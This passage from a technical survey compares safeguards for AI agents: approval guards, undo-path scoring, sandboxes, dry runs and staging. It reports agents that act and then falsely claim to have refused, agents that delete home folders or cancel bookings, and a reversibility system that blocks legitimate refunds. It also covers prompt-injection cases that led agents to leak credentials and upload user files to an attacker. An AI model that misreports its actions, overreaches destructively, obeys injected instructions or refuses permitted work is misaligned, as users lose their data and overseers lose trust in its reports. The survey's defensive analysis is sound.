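The session guard uses the five classes but also considers what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises to R4 any later call that could send information out, unless the call goes to an approved address. Opening a web page counts, because the requested address can contain stolen text. The last row shows that all 11 extra attack actions depend on this choice.

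There is a good argument for treating web visits this way. *Unsafe Only in Combination* points out that an untrusted message, a private database and a tool that sends data out may each be useful alone but allow a leak when combined. Classifying each tool separately would miss this.

The overall increase looks small, at nine extra requests in 1,209 benign runs, but it came from tasks involving the chat program Slack, where requests rose from 34 to 47. In general office tasks, requests fell from 28 to 24. All 11 extra attack actions were also in the Slack tasks.

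The replay doesn't show that the guard would have prevented 29 attacks, because nobody answered the approval requests and a person might have approved some of the harmful actions. The figure also leaves out 18 successful attacks that the researchers couldn't tie to one action. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and newer models may be vulnerable to different attacks.

An action's reversibility class also doesn't show whether the user wanted it. *Same Action, Different Justification* makes this point with pairs of irreversible actions that have the same tool, target and details, but only one action in each pair traces back to a genuine request from the user. A payment requested by the office manager and one requested in a planted email are both R4, so whoever approves a payment needs to see where the request came from.

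### Searching for a way back

A fixed label doesn't specify how to undo an action. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a system that looks for a sequence of undo steps before it allows a call. An expert first writes rules for every tool that changes something, including which other tool reverses it. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR checks these rules against the current state of the database and gives each undo step a score from 0 to 1:

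- An exact inverse scores w, the expert's confidence in the rule.
- An action that can be reversed only under some condition scores w if the condition holds now, and 0 if it doesn't.
- Compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss is a number the expert sets for costs such as a cancellation fee.
- An effect that reaches outside the system or uses something up for good scores 0.

The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step. If φ(u) is the score of step u in the sequence π, then

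φ(π) = min φ(u) for all u in π

POLAR blocks the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a complete undo sequence. Suppose w is 0.9 for cancelling a booking. With a loss of 0.1 the score is 0.81 and the booking goes ahead, but with a loss of 0.2 the score is 0.72 and POLAR blocks it. POLAR doesn't test the undo by carrying it out.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six small and mid-sized models on airline, retail and telecom customer service tasks. It improved the average score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other two, which were the strongest, got worse. On retail tasks, five of the six models got worse, by as much as 0.24.

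The search itself may not have produced the gains. In a separate airline test, the researchers kept only the rules for exact inverses. No airline tool had such a rule, so POLAR blocked almost every change. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system, so for a weak model, blocking nearly every change worked about as well as searching for a way to undo it.

On retail tasks, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may legitimately want. It blocked 150 calls to the returns tool from one model alone. Kang and colleagues think this may explain the lower scores, but nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented. POLAR would serve customers better if it passed returns to a person instead of refusing them. The researchers built a version that asks for confirmation,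 but withheld its results because their records conflicted.

### The share of reversible tools

Zhai and colleagues study reversibility across a whole task when a user changes the instructions while the agent is working. They define the reversibility ratio as the share of available tools that either change nothing or have effects that can be exactly undone. Their main claim is that this ratio limits how well an agent can adapt. They argue that even a better model can't recall a delivered email, so the remedy is to change the tools or postpone the irreversible steps.

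They tested this with DeepSeek-V3, a language model, on three simulated tasks: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. They varied the ratio from 100% to 25% by enabling different tools, and wrote the new instructions to contradict the first action that couldn't be exactly undone. For example, one instruction asked for an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent a proposal for an indoor dinner. Another copy of the model scored the results from 1 to 5.

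| Reversibility ratio | Undo back to the conflict | Start again | Carry on without undoing | New instructions known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.70 | 3.93 | 3.70 | 3.89 |
| 75% | 3.06 | 3.07 | 2.78 | 3.83 |
| 50% | 2.84 | 2.80 | 2.96 | 3.52 |
| 25% | 2.92 | 2.67 | 2.92 | 3.36 |

The first method, the researchers' own, goes back to just before the earliest conflicting action, compensates for what it can't undo and continues from there. Over the whole experiment, it discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again, and quality was similar.

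Scores were lower when fewer tools were reversible, which fits the claim. But they also fell when the agent knew the final instructions from the start and had nothing to undo, so some of the drop probably comes from harder tasks. The gap between that ideal case and the researchers' method was widest when 75% of tools were reversible and shrank to 0.44 at 25%, although the paper's text gives 0.87 for the gap at 25%. Carrying on with the new instructions did at least as well as undoing at three of the four ratios.

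The ratio also counts tools instead of calls. A task with one payment tool among twenty has a ratio of 95%, but the agent can still pay the wrong supplier. The ratio is more useful for comparing two sets of tools for the same job than for deciding whether a particular call is safe.

### Can models make the judgement themselves?

If a model could reliably tell when not to act, software would need fewer rules. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in a pair differ by one change that makes the second wrong to carry out, such as a missing detail or two records that contradict each other. To get a pair right, the model has to complete the first task and either refuse the second or ask about it. A model that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that decides at random whether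 to act gets at most a quarter.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. On average, models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but held back on only 59.1% of those they shouldn't have. They were no more careful when a task would change something, holding back correctly in 58.5% of such cases and in 61.8% of those that asked only for information.

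In 115 runs, 2.6% of those in which the model should have held back, it acted and then told the user it had refused. This is worse than an ordinary mistake because the user has no reason to look for damage. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten of its runs on tasks that would change something.

Other models acted first and noticed the problem afterwards. Seven models were given contradictory instructions for rebooking a flight and cancelled the existing booking before pointing out the contradiction, which would have left the traveller with no flight. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only a low balance in the simulated account stopped them. In 74% of failures where the warning appeared during the task, the model had already received it and carried on, so reading more carefully wouldn't have been enough.

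Newer models may do better, but progress has been uneven. From one generation to the next, the Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks and worse at holding back.

A model may judge an action correctly and still not follow that judgement. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) presented situations in which an action was possible but against policy to three open-weight models (ones that anyone can download). They asked each model whether to block the action, and separately measured which action it preferred. Qwen judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it in 16 of 60 test cases, Mistral in 35 and Gemma in all 60.

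The researchers then altered the models' internal activity. A change that pushed a model strongly towards the answer "block" had only 1.0% to 3.6% as much effect on its choice of action as a change aimed directly at that choice. But writing "block" into the model's instructions from outside strongly shifted its preference. This partly supports having a separate program make the judgement, though it is safer still if the program can stop the call. The experiment measured preferences in a simulated workspace, not completed actions, so its counts aren't rates of harmful behaviour.

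Prompting can help models somewhat. Cuadron and colleagues had agents verify and reconsider each step that would change something, and also removed outdated material from their context. One Qwen model's score rose by a relative 28% on airline tasks and 11% on retail tasks, while Claude's rose by 9% and 7%. Because the method combines several measures, these gains don't show how much the checks before each step contributed. *SABER* (2026), a test of programming agents that shares its name with Cuadron and colleagues' work but is unrelated, found that refusing unsafe requests wasn't enough. Agents also had to choose actions that needed few permissions and preserve the project's existing state.

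### Too many requests

Sending every doubtful call to a person can cause approval fatigue. Someone who has approved fifty harmless requests in a row may approve the next without reading it. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the session guard would have interrupted 651 of the 770 originally successful benign runs at least once.

However, requiring approval for fewer actions lets more harmful ones through. If a reviewer rejects a harmful action with probability c when asked, the session guard would stop 29c of the 29 attack actions on average. The rule that requires approval only for severe actions could stop at most nine, even with a perfect reviewer, so the guard does better whenever c is above 9/29, or about 31%. A reasonably attentive reviewer should exceed that rate, but one who approves everything out of habit wouldn't. Waghmare and Sufi have no data on how people answer such requests, so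 nobody can tell from the replay which rule would prevent more harm.

Saving copies first can reduce requests, but only for some work. In the replay, it removed only one request from the benign runs. About 96% of the requests in those runs came from airline, retail and telecom customer service, where a saved file can't undo a booking or a refund. A pre-approved budget is more promising for such actions. A shop could let its agent make refunds of up to $50, with a daily limit, and have it ask about anything larger. Such a budget also accounts for severity, which the five classes leave out.

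In the office manager's folder, most of the changes are to files, so copies help much more. If the software required her approval for every write, it would interrupt her 51 times, for three new folders, forty moves, six deletions, the index and the email. If it instead records where each file came from and saves the deleted and overwritten ones, it can let the agent make the first fifty changes, notify the files' owners, and ask the manager only about the email.

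## Comparison with sandboxes and dry runs

Sandboxes and dry runs, like saved copies, can reduce approval requests. Many developers of coding agents run the agent in a sandbox instead of relying on saved copies, and some tools offer a dry run before a risky command. A sandbox limits what a process can reach, and a dry run predicts what a command would change. Staging, quarantine and the outbox let the action go ahead but keep its effects where people can still withdraw them.

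### Fewer requests

Claude Code originally asked for approval before most commands and all file changes. In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox built on the operating system's restrictions. Inside it, the agent can change files in its working folder and contact approved sites without asking. The same limits apply to any program the agent starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

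By these figures, a sandbox reduces every 100 interruptions to 16 in Claude Code and 60 in Cursor. A product that asks about more things to begin with has more requests to remove, so the larger drop doesn't show that Anthropic's sandbox is better. Both companies reported their own figures, which don't measure damage.

Fewer requests should still help with approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. With a sandbox, the remaining requests mostly concern actions outside its boundary, which deserve closer review.

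Sandbox boundaries vary between products. By default, the code editor Zed stops its agent from using the network, writing outside the project, or writing to the folder where Git keeps the project's history. A mistaken command can therefore damage the current files but not the saved versions. But the agent needs permission even to make an ordinary Git commit.

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has no network access by default and can write only in the active workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A separate policy determines when it must ask for approval. OpenAI's own staff use "auto-review" for requests to go outside the sandbox (OpenAI, 2026). A second agent examines the planned action and the recent context, and approves the action if it is low-risk or the user has clearly authorized it. Such a reviewer can be wrong. Anthropic says its own automatic mode catches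 about 83% of "overeager" actions before they run, so it misses about one in six.

### The Codex deletions

In July 2026 users complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files while working in Codex. Willison (2026) reproduces an explanation by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened in full access mode, without a sandbox or auto-review. The model tried to change HOME, which stores the location of the user's home folder, to point to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

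Programmers often redirect HOME this way to keep a test from touching a user's settings. But the change applies only to the process that makes it and the programs that process starts. If an agent changes HOME in one command and cleans up in a separate one, the cleanup may still use the original location.

Codex's default sandbox would have stopped the agent from deleting anything outside the workspace. It probably wouldn't have saved the project itself, since most people keep their projects inside the home folder and the agent has permission to delete files in the workspace.

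The explanation doesn't show how much a sandbox lowers the risk, because that would require knowing how many people used each mode. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changes Sottiaux's "most commonly" to the stronger "almost always". It also reports that developers had seen the model delete whole production databases. Confusion about the home folder wouldn't explain the loss of a database on another machine, so there may have been more than one cause.

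According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare but said they shouldn't happen even in unprotected mode. It promised extra safeguards and began steering users towards safer modes. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports, citing The Decoder, that Codex now checks the target of a deletion before carrying it out. OpenAI's staff were already better protected than these users, because the settings OpenAI published in May allowed either read-only access or writing only within the workspace.

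In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, an unverified forum report, a user says they gave the agent full access because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts. They later found about 240 GB of files missing. If a sandbox obstructs ordinary work, people may turn it off, so a looser one that they leave on may protect them better.

### What a sandbox leaves open

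A sandbox doesn't prevent damage inside the area where the agent is allowed to work, such as the mass deletion that Cordon stopped in tests by Chen and colleagues. A sandbox could limit the number of deletions, as Cordon did, but if each deletion takes effect immediately, the sandbox can stop the command only after the first files have been deleted.

Nine of Cordon's 45 test workflows involved mass deletions, and they account for most of the cases that Cordon slowed down. In those workflows, Cordon had to record the pending deletions, abort the batch and let the agent continue from the restored state.

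Chen and colleagues also point out that a sandbox doesn't determine which of its results should reach the real files. If an agent damages a file while working on a copy of a project inside a container, the original is safe only until someone copies the whole result back, including the damaged file.

Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine that contains only the folder the user has chosen and a settings folder. Anthropic concedes that the agent could still damage the chosen folder. Cowork can open a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last option would block a deletion like the one that removed the Davidov family's photos. But an agent with write access can still destroy a photo by overwriting it with an empty file.

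A sandbox can prevent leaks, which saved copies can't do. In an internal test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt with hidden instructions to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A sandbox can block access to both the credentials file and the outside address.

Data can still leak through an approved address. Someone reported to Anthropic that a malicious file in a Cowork user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account at Anthropic. The sandbox allowed the connection because Cowork must contact Anthropic to work. Anthropic then changed the program that relays this traffic to accept only the session's own access token. Anyone who approves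 an address therefore has to consider everything an agent could do there.

Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. The security software on an office computer can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators have to examine exported logs afterwards. In an early version, the agent's main program also ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved that program outside and kept only code execution inside.

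### How dry runs work

*The blast radius principle* (2026), a blog post on commands written by AI, recommends a dry run before `git clean -fdx`, which deletes every untracked file. Adding `n` to the flags makes Git list the files without deleting them.

The copying program rsync has a similar option. Suppose an agent has to update the photos in a backup folder that also holds tax records. The command `rsync -a --delete photos backup/` makes the subfolder backup/photos match the current photos. With a slash after `photos`, the same command makes the whole backup folder match them, so it deletes the tax records. Adding `--dry-run` and `--itemize-changes` makes rsync print the copies and deletions it would make, and the tax records would appear in the list. The list is usually accurate because rsync does the same comparison as in a real run and only skips the changes. But a dry run doesn't transfer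 any data, so it won't show that the destination would run out of space.

Terraform, a tool that builds servers and databases from a written description, makes a more elaborate prediction:

1. Terraform updates its record of what it has already built by asking the hosting company.
2. It compares this record with the description.
3. It lists what it would create, change, replace or destroy.
4. The user can save this plan in a file and apply it later, and Terraform then carries out that plan instead of making a new one.

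Replacements deserve the most attention in a Terraform plan. If the hosting company can't change a database setting in place, Terraform destroys the database and builds an empty one, even if the user asked for only a small change. The plan marks some values, such as a new server's address, as "known after apply" because they don't exist yet. A saved plan can also contain passwords in readable form, so it needs the same protection as the passwords themselves.

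Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines, offers two kinds of dry run. The client version only prepares the request on the user's computer. The server version sends the request to the system that controls the machines, which checks it, fills in default values and applies the organization's rules, but doesn't store the result. The server version can find errors that the client version misses, such as a program with no memory limit when the organization's rules require one.

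A server-side dry run in Kubernetes requires the same permissions as the real change. An agent that can preview a deletion can also carry it out, so a dry run is no substitute for limited credentials. Because Kubernetes doesn't store the result of a dry run, it never tries to start the program, so a lack of free memory on the machines may show up only in the real run.

### How predictions go wrong

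The world can change between the preview and the real run. Suppose an agent previews the deletion of all logs more than 30 days old, and its user approves the list the next morning. By then more logs have passed the 30-day limit, and the same command would delete those too. It is safer to delete only the files on the approved list and skip any that have changed since.

Terraform rejects a saved plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made. This catches changes that colleagues make through Terraform. But if someone alters a server by hand on the hosting company's website, the record stays the same and Terraform applies the old plan.

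Later steps may also depend on results that a dry run doesn't produce. Gemini CLI was supposed to create a folder and then move files into it. A dry run creates no folder, so a preview of the moves must either fail or be based on the assumption that the folder will exist. That assumption would have hidden the fault that destroyed the files. The problem is worse for agents than for fixed scripts because an agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last one.

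Many tools have no reliable preview. The `rm` command, for example, has no dry-run option, but a user can put `echo` in front of it to print the command as the shell would run it. In the December 2025 deletion, this would have shown `~/` as the full path of the home folder. The printed command reveals a wrong target but doesn't list the files inside it. Software can check the account number and balance before a payment, but the bank may still reject the transfer.

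A preview can cause damage. A programmer who adds a dry-run option to a script has to make it disable every line that changes something, and any line they miss will make a real change during the preview. Some ordinary commands also look like dry runs, such as the `prisma migrate diff` command that wiped a live database.

### Running a command first and accepting its changes later

Running the command in isolation and recording what it does avoids many of these errors. In 2003, Zhenkai Liang, V. N. Venkatakrishnan and R. Sekar built Alcatraz, an early system of this kind for trying out untrusted programs on Linux. It redirected a program's file changes to a hidden store, much as a staging area does. At the end, the user received a summary and could open the changed files before committing or discarding the changes.

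The shell tool `try` does the same for commands typed in a Linux terminal. A user puts `try` in front of a command, and the tool runs the command on a copy-on-write layer, lists the changed files and asks whether to commit them. But it leaves the network open, so it isn't safe for a program the user doesn't trust.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines this approach with a sandbox for agents. Linux enforces the fixed limits, such as which folders a command can read. A supervising program handles what depends on the running command, including redirecting its file changes to a private layer. Sandlock can also use BranchFS for this layer. Afterwards, the user can commit the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. A dry-run mode shows the changes without applying them.

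Unlike an ordinary dry run, a staged run lets later steps use the files that earlier steps created. Committing the captured changes is also safer than discarding them and running the command again, because the second run might do something different.

Agents run many short commands, so the time a sandbox takes to start adds up. In Wang and Zheng's tests, Sandlock took about 6 milliseconds to run a trivial command, and Docker took about 44 times as long on the same computer. At those speeds, 50 commands would take about 0.3 seconds in Sandlock and 13 seconds in Docker. Wang and Zheng also give rough start-up times of 30 milliseconds for lightweight tools such as bubblewrap, 100 for the virtual machine system Firecracker and 200 for Google's gVisor, but they did not measure these themselves.

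Sandlock passed all ten of Wang and Zheng's checks on access and resource limits, including attempts to read forbidden files and contact unapproved addresses. None of the checks tested whether it captures, commits or discards file changes correctly. Sandlock needs a recent version of Linux, and Wang and Zheng still recommend a virtual machine when hostile users share a computer.

Sandlock doesn't capture network effects, so a dry run can send a real email if the command has permission to reach the mail server. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until commit, as an outbox would, but haven't built this. For now, a user can divide a job into stages with different permissions. For example, one stage can read private data without network access and pass only its results to a second stage that can go online. This limits what the second stage can leak, but a hijacked first stage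 could still put private data in its results.

### One task under four methods

Suppose a server is running out of disk space. An engineer asks an agent to delete all logs more than 30 days old and then email her nine teammates. The log folder holds 4,000 files that old, totaling 60 GB. Twelve are payment records that another program saves there, and an auditor will ask for them next week.

With plain execution, the agent deletes all 4,000 files and sends the email. When the auditor asks for the payment records, the team can recover them only if a backup includes them.

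A sandbox that allows writing only in the log folder doesn't save the twelve records, because they are in that folder. It would help if the agent got the path wrong and tried to empty a different folder. The engineer also has to let the agent reach the mail server, so unless something limits the recipients, the agent could send the contents of the logs to anyone.

A dry run lists the 4,000 files before the agent deletes any. Few people would read that many names, but if the software groups the files by the program that wrote them, the payment records appear on their own line. The engineer can exclude them if she notices that line, but otherwise the agent deletes them permanently, as it would without a dry run.

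With staging, the engineer reviews the same grouped list and the email waiting in the outbox. Suppose she again misses the payment records and commits. The software moves the files to quarantine for 30 days and sends the email. The following week, she restores the twelve records for the auditor. If the email was wrong, she can only send a correction.

The disk is still almost full, though, because the 60 GB stays in use until the retention window ends. Moving the quarantine to another disk frees the space at once but requires copying 60 GB. The email also has to say accurately when the space will be available. If the company deletes logs after 30 days to protect its customers' privacy, quarantine keeps their data for another month. Cordon's limit on deletions wouldn't help much here, because the engineer asked for thousands of files to be deleted.

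| Method | Seen beforehand | Prevented | Can be undone | What can leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain execution | Nothing | Nothing | Only what a separate backup covers | Anything the agent can read and send | None until something goes wrong |
| Sandbox | Requests to cross the boundary | Changes and connections outside the boundary | Nothing | Data sent to approved addresses | Start-up time, setup and some blocked work |
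| Dry run | Predicted changes | Whatever the reviewer rejects | Nothing | Secrets in the preview, and anything sent in the real run | An extra run and a review |
| Staging with quarantine and an outbox | Actual file changes and waiting messages | Whatever the reviewer rejects | File changes, until the retention window ends | Data in approved messages, in calls that bypass the outbox and in retained copies | Disk space, delay, a review and an adapter for each tool |

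The engineer would do best to combine staging, sandboxes and dry runs. Staging works only if the agent has no other route to the real logs or the mail server, and a sandbox can close those routes. A dry run adds little where staging already shows the actual changes. It is more useful for tools such as Terraform, because a staging area on the engineer's own machine can't hold a change to a hosting company's servers.
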